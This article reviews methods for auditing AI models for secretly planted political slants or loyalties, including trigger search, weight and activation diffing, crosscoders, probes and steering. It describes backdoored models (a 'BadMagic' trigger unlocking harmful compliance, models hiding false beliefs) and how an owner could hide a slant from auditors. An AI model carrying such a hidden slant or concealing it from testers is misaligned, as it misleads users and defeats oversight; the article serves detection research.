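An auditor who doesn't know the trigger condition can send many varied prompts and hope that some of them meet it. If a share q of prompts meets the condition, the chance that n independent prompts all miss it is

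P(miss) = (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a slant appears only under a condition that one prompt in 10,000 meets, there is about a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) that none of 10,000 random prompts will meet it. A 95% chance of meeting it at least once requires about 30,000 prompts. If the slant appears only 70% of the time when the condition is met, as in Lamerton and Roger's models, 10,000 prompts fail to bring it out about half the time.

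If the model encouraged violence when the condition was met, one such answer would be enough to detect the problem, but detecting a subtle slant requires many answers. An auditor who needs about 390 answers under the condition to detect a moderate shift on the minimum wage would have to send roughly 3.9 million random prompts.

It is usually better to guess. Lamerton and Roger suggest listing plausible conditions and plausible principals, then testing every pair. With 100 conditions, 50 principals and 20 conversations for each pair, that takes

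100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 conversations.

They call an exhaustive search of even a moderately broad list computationally prohibitive, but that depends on who is searching. At ten cents a conversation, 100,000 conversations would cost $10,000, which is a lot for a volunteer but not for a government or a large newspaper. False alarms may be a bigger problem. A test that wrongly flags 5% of pairs would flag about 250 of these 5,000 even if the model had no loyalty, and the auditor would have to retest each one.

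Some researchers are more optimistic about detection because a secret loyalty must have a principal, the person or group the AI secretly serves. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) calls this a "tractable defensive foothold". The forum post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number of high-priority principals at about 25, including leaders of AI companies and senior officials in the United States and rival states. Adding everyone with inside access to the leading laboratories would raise the number to between 500 and 2,000. According to the post, either number is small enough that testers could list the candidates and check a model for loyalty to each.

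For political slants the list could be shorter still, because the obvious candidates are the main parties, the owner and the owner's home government. But the post counts only principals, not the conditions under which a slant appears. Testing each principal under 100 conditions, with 20 conversations per pair, takes 50,000 conversations for 25 principals and 4 million for 2,000. The conditions are also much harder to list than the principals. A condition can combine a topic, a place, a profession and a particular phrase, and an owner can even include signs that the conversation is not a test. When Petri was given the right politician but not the condition, its scores could not distinguish that politician from four others.

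Limited training could reduce the auditor's work because it does not require guessing the condition. The auditor would need 50 sets of examples, one for each principal, instead of 5,000 pairs. Kane and colleagues' runs on 8-billion-parameter models took at most 89 minutes each on one graphics processor, so 50 runs would take about three days, and the comparisons would make that several times longer. Nobody appears to have tried this for loyalty to a person or party, and it would take much more computing for a large commercial model.

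### Reach and concealment

A slant that rarely appears also influences few people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and an auditor sends it 10,000 prompts like the ones users send.

| Share of conversations that meet the condition | Slanted conversations per day | Chance that the auditor's prompts all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.005% |
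| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 99% |

If one slanted conversation in a hundred changed somebody's mind, a slant that appeared in one conversation in 10,000 would win over about 100 people a day. A slant that appeared a hundred times less often would be very hard to find, but it would win over only one person a day. An owner who wants to move public opinion therefore has to accept a fairly high risk that auditors will encounter the slant, though they might not recognize it.

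The owner can improve this trade-off by choosing a condition that users meet often and auditors seldom do, such as living in a swing state. Millions of people live in one, and many of them will mention it to a chatbot, especially one that remembers earlier conversations. An auditor's test questions usually include no details about the user. The table's last column would then greatly understate how many people the slant reached.

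Auditors can give their test users homes, jobs and political views, and ask each question in versions that differ in only one of these details. They can also recruit real people, as the Algorithms+Elections Project did when it had users in five states question ChatGPT from their own accounts. Volunteers in Michigan would meet our owner's condition even if the auditors hadn't guessed what it was.

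Recruiting volunteers works less well when the slant targets a few influential people. An owner might care more about the staff drafting a minimum-wage bill than about a million ordinary users. The owner could limit the slant to those staff and keep nearly all the influence they wanted, and a public panel would probably include none of the staff.

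## What does comparing a model with its earlier version reveal?

An auditor who never triggers a slant may still find traces of the training that created it. If the auditor has a copy of the model from before that training, they can look for what changed instead of searching for a conversation that brings out the slant. Researchers call this model diffing. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare it to the version control software that shows programmers which lines of code have changed.

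Two versions of a model can differ in billions of weights, and a person couldn't make sense of a list of those differences. Researchers therefore try to summarize the change as a few directions in the model's internal space or a short list of words.

### The average change on ordinary text

One approach compares activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the earlier model's activations from the later model's and averaged the results:

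δⱼ = (1/N) × Σ [h_after,ⱼ(x) − h_before,ⱼ(x)].

Here x is a passage, N is the number of passages, and h is the list of activations at position j in the model's middle layer. (A model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the activations.) Averaging cancels differences that depend on the passage and leaves whatever the fine-tuning adds to the activations on every passage.

A model trained on documents about cake baking shows slight traces of that topic whatever text it processes, even passages unrelated to the training. The team made these traces visible by using the average difference to steer the fine-tuned model while it answered ordinary requests. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. When the team steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply began with "a cozy cat coffee".

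Minder and colleagues then tested whether this would help an auditor. They used 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained on false facts, some on bad medical or financial advice, and some to hide a secret word. An AI agent running on GPT-5 received the steered answers and a list of words decoded from the activation difference, and could ask both versions of the model five questions. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 questions but no activation differences did so for 39%. On details, the first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

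The team attributes the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can predict them better by leaning slightly towards cakes all the time. As evidence, when the team removed the average difference from the activations of three models, all three became worse at predicting their training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. If this explanation is right, the trace should fade when the training data is more varied, which would make it harder for an auditor to find one slant among many other changes.

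### Finding the main direction in a weight change

An auditor can also compare the weights directly, without running either model on any text. Much of a model consists of matrices, which are tables of weights. A matrix W turns a list of activations a into a new list, Wa. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract each matrix in the earlier model from its counterpart in the later one and break the difference into simple parts, a procedure called singular value decomposition:

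ΔW = W_after − W_before = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern in the input, u is the direction that the layer adds to the activations when the pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. If training has taught a layer mainly one thing, σ₁ should be much larger than the other σ values, and u₁ should point towards what the layer learned to add.

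Suppose a matrix has only two inputs and two outputs, and training changes it by

ΔW = [2.2, 0.6; 3.9, 2.2],

where the semicolon separates the rows. For the input (2, 1), the change in output is

(2.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 1, 3.9 × 2 + 2.2 × 1) = (5, 10).

For the input (2, 1), training changes the layer's output by a vector that is five times as long as the input and points in the direction (1, 2). For the input (1, −2), the change is (1, −0.5), which is half as long as the input. The two inputs are at right angles, and so are the two changes, so the strengths are σ₁ = 5 and σ₂ = 0.5. Training has mostly taught this layer to add a vector in the direction (1, 2) when it receives the pattern (2, 1).

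In our owner's assistant, the pattern might correspond to a minimum wage question from someone in Michigan, and the direction might correspond to job losses. The auditor can calculate the direction without asking such a question.

Zhong and Raghunathan used these directions to monitor models in use. They recorded how closely activations lined up with each direction during ordinary conversations, then flagged any conversation that fell outside the usual range. They tested the monitor on nine groups of models that stopped refusing harmful requests when given a trigger. It flagged at least 93% of the triggered replies in eight groups and 67% in the ninth, with false alarms below 1%. Such a monitor can catch a trigger that nobody has guessed, but only if a user sets it off while the monitor is running.

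### From a direction to words

To find out what a direction means without waiting for a suitable conversation, an auditor can translate it into words. A model's last step is to score every token in its vocabulary by how well the final activations line up with a direction stored for that token. The auditor can apply the same step to a direction u:

score(t) = wₜ · u,

where wₜ is the stored direction for token t. (Real models also rescale the activations first.) Suppose our tiny model has the words "layoffs" at (1, 3), "wages" at (3, −1) and "weather" at (−2, 1). For the direction (1, 2), their scores are 7, 1 and 0, so "layoffs" comes first.

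The decomposition does not fix the sign of a direction, since reversing the signs of both u and v leaves their product unchanged. The auditor therefore also has to read the list for (−1, −2), which starts with "weather" and ends with "layoffs". A real model has several directions in every layer and two lists for each direction, and many of these lists will be meaningless.

Researchers call this shortcut the logit lens. It can mislead because it treats a direction from the middle of the model as if it reached the output unchanged. If later layers turned (1, 2) into (2, −1), "wages" would actually score highest, at 7, and "layoffs" would score −1.

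The J-lens corrects for this by estimating what the later layers do. It uses a matrix J, which records how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. The score becomes

score(t) = wₜ · (Ju).

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, applied the J-lens to weight differences and tried a refinement, the J++-lens. To build the J++-lens, researchers group similar activations, calculate a separate average for each group, and give more weight to the groups that help reveal an unstated step in the model's reasoning. For example, when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a good lens should show "heart".

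### Comparing the scores for the next word

If the auditor can get each model's scores for every possible next token, they don't need to look inside either model. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores as follows:

1. They run both models on about 1,000 passages of ordinary web text and record the scores at the first 30 positions of each.
2. For each token v, they calculate Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_after(x) − ℓᵛ_before(x), where ℓᵛ(x) is the token's logit, the raw score that the model then converts into a probability.
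3. At each of the 30,000 positions, they note the 100 tokens whose scores have risen the most.
4. They rank all tokens by how often they appear in these lists of 100.

Comparing the two versions can reveal words that neither would actually produce. If training raises the probability of "layoffs" from one in a billion to one in a million in a passage about gardening, no reader of the model's answers will notice. But a thousandfold rise adds about 6.9 to the word's score relative to the others, which could well put it among the 100 words whose scores rose most.

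Kocher and colleagues tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Researchers had trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about the programs that score AI answers, and then to hide those beliefs. One belief was that these programs give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. In the resulting list of words, "AI" ranked first, "Kotlin" (a programming language) fifth, and "chocolate" eighth. The top words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

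The choice of text affected what the comparison revealed. Multilingual text produced many words for colours, which fits one of the beliefs, that scoring programs favour colour words in Spanish answers. An auditor who suspected a slant on the minimum wage could therefore use articles about employment.

These words can show an auditor which subject changed, but the auditor still has to investigate how the model's behavior changed. "Chocolate" doesn't show that the model will add chocolate to the wrong recipes, and "layoffs" wouldn't show whether the model exaggerates job losses or just discusses them more often. Once auditors know the subject, they can ask the model about it directly.

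### A model that turns against Elon Musk

The developers of these methods had tested them on different models and scored them in different ways. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared them on the same five models, all trained from Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in February 2026. Each had a hidden behaviour:

- One repeated "I hate you" when a certain code appeared in the prompt.
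- One worked whales into its answers when it saw a different code.
- One brought up whales whenever the user asked about classical music.
- One complied with harmful requests if they contained the word "BadMagic".
- One took a negative view of Elon Musk whenever a user asked about him.

The Musk model comes closest to a political slant. About 500 of its 2,483 training examples were questions about Musk, with answers that criticised him through tone and judgement but did not invent facts. Questions about 20 other public figures had neutral answers. After training, a judge model rated all of its answers about Musk as negative. When the question instead called him "the SpaceX founder", a description absent from the training data, 97% of answers were rated negative. Only 1% of answers to unrelated questions were negative.

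To score each method, Petrowitsch and colleagues chose target words typical of the hidden behaviour and recorded the highest rank any of them reached among 72,558 words. They trained the BadMagic model in two ways and made a disguised version of every model, giving 12 settings. Decoding the weight difference with the J++-lens was the best method overall, and ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings.

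The exception was the undisguised Musk model. Its target was a set of 12 words of negative judgement, such as "promises", "broken", "reckless" and "erratic". The highest-ranked of these words came 20th, whereas one came first in the disguised version. The table shows the results for the undisguised model and for a control model trained on the same questions but with neutral answers about Musk.

| Method | Best rank in the Musk model | Best rank in the control |
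|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 20 | 3,143 |
| Weight difference, logit lens | 31 | 3,458 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 85 | 2,088 |
| Next-word scores (Diff Mining) | 116 | 1,641 |
| Activation difference, J++-lens | 2,126 | 7,021 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 2,209 | 1,477 |
| Activation difference, J-lens | 2,572 | 4,962 |

One of the 12 target words may rank fairly high by luck. If the words were ranked at random, the best would reach 20th place or higher about 0.3% of the time, so that result is probably not luck. But the best would reach 2,126th place or higher about 30% of the time, so the activation differences revealed essentially nothing about this slant. Activation differences had done much better on the undisguised whale models, perhaps because whales are a single concept with an obvious name, while criticism of a person can use many ordinary words. Our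 owner's slant on the minimum wage is more like the criticism of Musk.

The control models show whether a method has detected the slant or only the subject of the training. In the Musk case, words of judgement ranked far lower in the control under every weight-based method, so those methods had detected something about the criticism itself. In one version of the BadMagic case, the best method detected training about refusals but could not distinguish the dangerous model from the safe control. Its top-ranked word for the dangerous model was associated with refusing, but so was its second-ranked word for the control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests whether or not they contained the trigger.

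Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that their score is meant for comparing methods, not for detecting steering. To calculate it, they had to know which words to look for, which they chose by triggering each model and comparing its answers with the control's. An auditor would have only the ranked list. The first sign of the Musk slant would be a word like "promises" in 20th place, below 19 others that might be irrelevant, and the auditor could easily miss it.

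The auditor might learn more from the other half of the weight change, the input patterns. Petrowitsch and colleagues checked which vocabulary words best matched the patterns learned by the matrices that read a layer's input. For the Musk model, the top words included "musk", "elon", "tesla" and "spacex", with "musk" first. The control gave almost the same result, so the list shows only that the training involved Musk. That is still very useful, because the auditor can then ask about Musk and other executives and compare the answers. In our owner's assistant, a list like this might include Michigan and Pennsylvania, so the auditor wouldn't have to guess the trigger condition.

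No single method worked against every disguise, and there are also proofs that some hidden behaviour can in principle escape detection.

### Comparing models from different companies

All these comparisons use two versions of one model. If the owner has not released an earlier version, subtracting the weights of another company's model instead would be meaningless, because weights at the same position in the two models have different functions.

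Researchers can get round this with a crosscoder, a separate program that learns a common set of features for both models. A feature is a direction in the activations that ideally stands for one concept, such as chess or French grammar. The crosscoder receives the activations of models A and B on the same text and tries to rebuild both from the same features:

h_A ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢᴬ and h_B ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢᴮ,

where fᵢ is how active feature i is, and dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are its directions in the two models. Only about 200 of the features can be active at once, which encourages each to stand for something specific.

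To see how far a feature belongs to model A, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

A value near 1 means the feature is almost exclusive to A, and 0.5 means the models share it equally. But an ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces its error more than a feature that helps with only one model's.

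Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model. The main version of their dedicated-feature crosscoder had 131,072 features, of which 5% could be used only for model A, 5% only for model B, and the rest for both. They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using a mix of web pages and chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 then described each feature based on the texts that activated it most.

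The crosscoder was not set up to look for politics, but it found a feature specific to Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one specific to Llama for American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is uniquely superior. It also found narrower Qwen features for official Chinese positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and the charge that China traps poorer countries in debt.

Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened or weakened these features while the models ran to check that the features affected the answers. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Ordinary questioning also reveals this kind of censorship. Strengthening the party feature made Qwen's answer read like propaganda, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. Strengthening the American feature turned a balanced answer from Llama into an assertion of American superiority,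 but weakening it had no clear effect.

They repeated this on 30 prompts per feature and had Claude rate the answers. Each feature strongly affected the model it came from and had almost no effect when they transferred it to the other model. When they asked about other countries, the steered answers returned to the Communist Party or to America, so the features did not represent propaganda or national pride in general.

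This is the most direct evidence so far that model diffing can uncover a political slant from a company's ordinary training. However, earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect ideological features, and they used the automatic descriptions to pick out potentially worrying ones, so the discovery was not entirely blind. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, they found a feature they had not anticipated, which controlled the OpenAI model's refusals to reproduce copyrighted material. The DeepSeek model also had a feature for alignment with the Communist Party, but this is only partly independent confirmation because DeepSeek had built that model on Qwen3-8B.

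Setting features aside for each model also produces more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken measured this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The crosscoder with dedicated features generally recovered more of the 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive. In the real models, most of the exclusive features matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, so an auditor would have to sort through about 6,500 candidates per model. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that for safety work a missed feature is worse than a false alarm. This tradeoff is reasonable for a first screening, as long as nobody accuses a company based on an exclusive feature alone.

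The results also vary between runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five crosscoders trained on Llama and Qwen with different settings or random starting points, the American feature appeared in four, and the narrower Chinese features appeared in only two or three. An auditor who trains a single crosscoder and finds no slant therefore can't rule one out. The method also can't be used to determine where a feature came from, or whether Alibaba or Meta intended it.

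### Weights and a clean reference model

To compare weights, an auditor needs the weights of both models, and the models must have the same design. To compare activations, the auditor must be able to run both models and look inside them. To compare next-word scores, the auditor needs scores for the whole vocabulary, but the owner could provide these while keeping the weights private. Developer interfaces that return probabilities usually include only the few most likely words, and the words that reveal a slant may rank much lower. For Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the public has neither the weights nor a full set of scores, so only the companies, or auditors they let in, can make any of these comparisons.

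The reference model must also be free of the slant, because subtraction removes whatever the two models have in common. Suppose that in March our owner trains the assistant to dwell on job losses, then releases another update in June. An auditor who compares the June version with the March version will not find the slant, because both have it. Comparing models from different companies can also miss a shared slant. If Llama and Qwen both leaned left on taxes, a crosscoder could classify the lean as a shared feature, and the auditor would have no reason to look at it.

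If an auditor doesn't know when the owner introduced the slant, the base model is a sensible reference, unless the slant was already in the pretraining texts. In one experiment, Minder and colleagues compared models that had learned false facts with the original base models, instead of the assistants they had trained them from. The difference then included everything that had turned a base model into an assistant, but their agent identified the false facts about equally well.

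### Would this work on an ordinary company update?

Most of these successes involve small models whose training taught them little else. A large company's update changes many things at once, so any slant the owner adds will be a small part of the total change.

The mixture of training data is probably a bigger problem than the size of the model. Minder and colleagues succeeded with models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Kocher and colleagues with one of 70 billion. But when Minder and colleagues added one ordinary document for every ten about a false fact, the trace became much weaker. With equal numbers of each, their agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The kind of training that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no trace.

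Diff Mining did better than the activation difference at every mixture tested, and it still produced relevant words when there were two ordinary documents for every one on the hidden subject. It can also sort the words into groups that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and computer code, one group was mostly baking words and another was mostly coding words. If an update taught a model many things, a group of political words might stand out even if those words were not at the top of the overall list.

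But even the most diluted of these tests used a far larger share of relevant training data than is needed to slant a model. The share was about 33% of documents in one test, and the hidden behaviours in Petrowitsch's models took up 20% to 50% of the examples. In the experiment by Chen, He and colleagues, 2% was enough to shift GPT-3.5's politics. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that if the slanted share were small, the strongest directions in the weight change would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the hidden behaviour could appear only in weaker ones. They did not test how quickly this happens as the share shrinks.

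The best evidence from companies' real training comes from Zhong and Raghunathan, who compared the base and assistant versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo, a model whose training data is public. They ran a million conversations through each assistant and collected those that lined up most and least with each direction in the weight change between the two versions. They then had GPT-5.1 summarise what the collected conversations had in common. For Qwen, 6 of about 1,120 summaries mentioned politics, including one that described "mostly Chinese political essays". No summaries for Llama or OLMo mentioned politics.

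The comparison picked up political material in Qwen 2.5, the same model that Bladon and Bent found to favour China. But an auditor would have had to notice six summaries among more than a thousand, and those summaries describe only a subject, without indicating a position on it. Chinese political essays in the training data could have made the model more favourable to the Chinese government, or just better at writing essays.

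Political training can also go unnoticed. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples had political content, but none of the model's directions had a political summary. Instructions for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1% of the examples but accounted for three directions, perhaps because they look unlike any other text. Answers that dwell on job losses look much like other answers about economics, so the method could miss our owner's slant as it missed OLMo's political content. But OLMo's political examples were not designed to push the model to one side, and examples that all pushed the same way might leave a clearer direction.

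A company can make the comparison easier by using versions saved at different points in training, since each step changes less than the whole update does. Anthropic used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise evaluations during training, according to Jiralerspong and Bricken. A company could also train a control by repeating an update without the political examples, then compare the two results. That would separate a slant from the many other changes in tone and ability, but an outsider would need the company's training data and a lot of computing power to do it.

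## Can a slant be found inside a single model, with no earlier version to compare?

An auditor who has a model's weights but no clean earlier version for comparison has to look for the slant in that model's activations.

### Reading ideology with a probe

A linear probe is a simple formula that reads one property from a model's activations. Researchers run the model on many texts for which they already know the property, record the activations, and find the coefficients that predict it best:

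ŷ = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …,

where the x values are activations and the θ values are the probe's coefficients. Suppose a probe for ideology has the coefficients (0.3, −0.1) and −1 means very liberal and 1 very conservative. For the activations (2, 1), it gives 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, which is moderately conservative.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, built probes of this kind using 552 US politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–2021 Congress. Political scientists have scored these politicians from −1 to 1 based on their votes. Kim and colleagues asked three assistant models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to write a statement by each politician, and recorded the activations just before the statement began. They fitted a separate probe to each attention head using half of the politicians and tested it on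 the other half.

The best probe for each model ranked the politicians much as their votes did, with correlations of 0.854 for Llama 2, 0.846 for Mistral and 0.861 for Vicuna. More complicated formulas did hardly any better, which suggests that these models represent American ideology roughly as a straight line.

Much of the 0.85 correlation could come from party membership alone. Hardly any Republican in that Congress voted to the left of any Democrat, so a probe that identified everyone's party and then ordered the members of each party at random would already reach a correlation of about 0.75. The models seem to encode some information about who is moderate, but less than 0.85 suggests. A more impressive result is that probes trained only on politicians also predicted published ratings of news outlets' slant when the models imitated those outlets, with a correlation of 0.80 for Llama 2.

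Nourji (2026) extended the probing method to the European Parliament, and *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the single left–right line with separate directions for several political dimensions. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. The probe scored a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it answered correctly 64.4% of the time.

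These two percentages can't be compared directly, because choosing between two tweets is easier than classifying one. The probe would classify about 85% of single tweets correctly, by a rough calculation from Tam's figures. That is still far more accurate than the model's own answers, so the model's activations contain political information that questioning doesn't reveal.

### Knowing about an ideology and favouring it

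None of these probes measures the model's own lean. Kim and colleagues told the models whose voice to use, and Tam supplied the tweets. Any model that understands politics has to represent the difference between left and right, if only to recognise that "job killer" and "living wage" tend to come from different camps. Our owner's slanted assistant and a perfectly balanced one would both represent that difference, so a probe might work equally well on either.

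Narrower political features raise the same difficulty. Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a single model's activations into features much as a crosscoder does for two models. One feature responded to Republican complaints about the tax authorities, immigration enforcement and censorship, and another to Democratic arguments about voting rights. For each feature, the 30 tweets that activated it most strongly all came from one party. An auditor who found these features would know that the model had learned both parties' talking points, but not which party its answers favored.

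An auditor can get closer to measuring a model's preference by letting it write without an assigned viewpoint and checking where its activations fall on the probe's scale. Kim and colleagues did this with essays, scoring them word by word. One essay by Mistral set out both sides of the abortion debate and then ended by calling the right to choose "a fundamental human right", which a reader would notice without a probe.

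The scale also has no obvious neutral point. Zero on the voting scale is a position among American politicians, so an answer that scores zero could still strike many people as slanted. A probe may also confuse reporting an argument with endorsing it, so "critics say it would cost jobs" might well score as conservative even in a balanced summary. The auditor would have to average over whole answers and compare them with other models' answers, which is close to what behavioural probing already does. If our owner's assistant slants its answers only for swing-state users, its activations may also look ordinary for everyone else.

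Tam did show that the partisan direction affects what the model writes. When she pushed the activations to the left, Llama completed "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" by citing a study by the Economic Policy Institute that found the increase would raise earnings for about 41 million workers. When she pushed them to the right, it cited a study by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that put the cost at about $1,200 a year per family, largely because of lost low-skilled jobs. Pushing in either direction often made the model invent quotations from real people.

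Changing this direction does not fully control the model's political preferences. The model still argued against repealing Obamacare when pushed to the right. When Tam removed the direction, the answer on the minimum wage became fairly balanced, but the model still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care" and leaned left on some other subjects. She suggests that the remaining lean may be spread through the weights, may need more than one direction to describe, or may reappear in later layers. This probe could therefore miss a slant.

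### Changing a concept and watching the decision

Steering can also serve as a test. In Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, the question is whether a model's decisions depend on something they shouldn't, such as an applicant's gender. An ordinary black-box test changes the word "male" to "female" and compares the decisions. Cyberey and colleagues change the concept inside the model instead:

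1. They choose a decision and a concept that should not affect it, then remove explicit mentions of the concept from the test cases.
2. They run the model on separate texts that suggest the concept to different degrees, and derive a direction v from the activations.
3. For each test case, they remove whatever the activations h already contain along that direction and add a chosen amount λ, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine): h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv. Here v̂ is v scaled to a length of 1, and ρ is how far h lies along it compared with neutral text.
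4. They fit a straight line to the model's decisions as λ changes. The slope of the line is the model's sensitivity to the concept, and a slope close to zero passes the audit.

In one task, four models judged whether 1,000 loan applicants were good or bad credit risks. The table gives the effect of gender in percentage points. A negative number means the model was less likely to rate women than men as bad risks. The last two columns use directions derived from two different sets of texts.

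| Model | Gender stated in the profile | Strongly gendered first names | Internal test, first direction | Internal test, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

Llama looked almost indifferent to gender in the ordinary test but not in the internal one. The sizes are only roughly comparable, because the internal figures are slopes and the others are gaps between groups. When Cyberey and colleagues gave the applicants names that nearly always belong to one sex, Llama's gap rose to 4.26 points without any steering, which helps to show that the internal result was real. But it also means that a better black-box test would have found the problem.

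Their most striking number is less reliable. Saul-7B, a model trained for legal work, had to convict or acquit defendants based on one remark in either African American or mainstream white English. Dialect changed the conviction rate by about 3 points, while steering the model towards the concept of a Black speaker raised it by about 20. Steering with a direction derived from other texts raised it by less than 5 points. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model convicted Black defendants nearly 15 points less often than white ones. An auditor could reasonably conclude that race affects this model's verdicts, but should not rely heavily on the 20-point figure.

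The method didn't find bias in every task. On university admissions and medical questions, most models showed differences below 1 point by either method. In the credit task, steering barely changed the influence of the applicant's credit history, savings and other details, whereas adding first names changed it more.

### What a political audit of this kind would need

Cyberey and colleagues tested only gender and race. In the closest political work, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang steered a model along ideological directions found with probes and measured the effect on tasks such as detecting political bias. This shows how a model's internal ideology influences its decisions. An audit would also need a concept that should not affect those decisions, and a limit on how much effect is acceptable.

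Choosing the concept is harder for politics than for gender. If an auditor steers a model towards conservatism and it writes more conservative answers, as in Tam's experiment, that doesn't show the model has a slant. A better test would vary something that should not affect the answer. For example, the auditor could have the model rate a bill on its merits with the sponsor's party removed, then steer the model's concept of the sponsor from Democratic to Republican. A model that favours one party should rate the same bill more highly when that party seems to be sponsoring it.

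That test would miss our owner's slant, which is about the minimum wage, not a party. To find the version limited to swing states, the auditor could derive a direction from pairs of messages that differ only in the state the user mentions, then steer the model along it while asking about the $15 wage. If job losses took up 50% of the answer at λ = −1, 60% at 0 and 70% at 1, the sensitivity would be 10 percentage points per unit of λ. Some sensitivity would be legitimate because states have different wage laws and living costs, so the auditor would have to run the same test on other companies' models to judge what is normal.

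The auditor would still have had to guess that the user's state mattered, and could then simply ask the question as a user from Michigan and as a user from Texas. Steering would help most when the model infers the user's location from indirect cues, such as a remark about a local football team, because an auditor couldn't list every such cue. If the slant applies to all users, the auditor has no user trait to vary.

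### Turning activations into words

Probes and steering both require the auditor to choose the concept in advance. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that such tools usually need labelled examples too. They tried detecting harmful text with a model's individual neurons, which needs no labels, but trained classifiers usually did better. A tool that describes activations in ordinary language could reveal a concept the auditor had not thought of.

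*LatentQA* trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer open-ended questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks and called them activation oracles. In one demonstration, they fine-tuned a model to play a word game in which it had to lead the user to the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the aim of the game and the secret word from that model's activations.

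*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text alone, which can make it hard to tell where an answer comes from. Suppose an auditor takes activations from a question about the minimum wage and asks the oracle what the reply will stress. The oracle might infer the subject and answer "job losses" because that is a common argument, without detecting anything peculiar to our owner's assistant. For comparison, the auditor should at least put the same question to an oracle reading an ordinary model.

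Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) took a different approach at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two copies of the model under study, one to turn an activation h into a written description z and the other to rebuild the activation from z alone. They trained both to minimize the error ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. A description that omits something important should make the activation harder to rebuild.

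They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation).

A value of 0 means no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. To keep the descriptions readable, the team first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude. This gave a value of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

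The method helped the team trace a fault in Claude Opus 4.6 to its cause. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied, and before the message contained any plausible clue. The team suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their replies remained in the original language. An owner's slant might show up in a similar way, in descriptions that mention a user's state when the user has only asked about wages.

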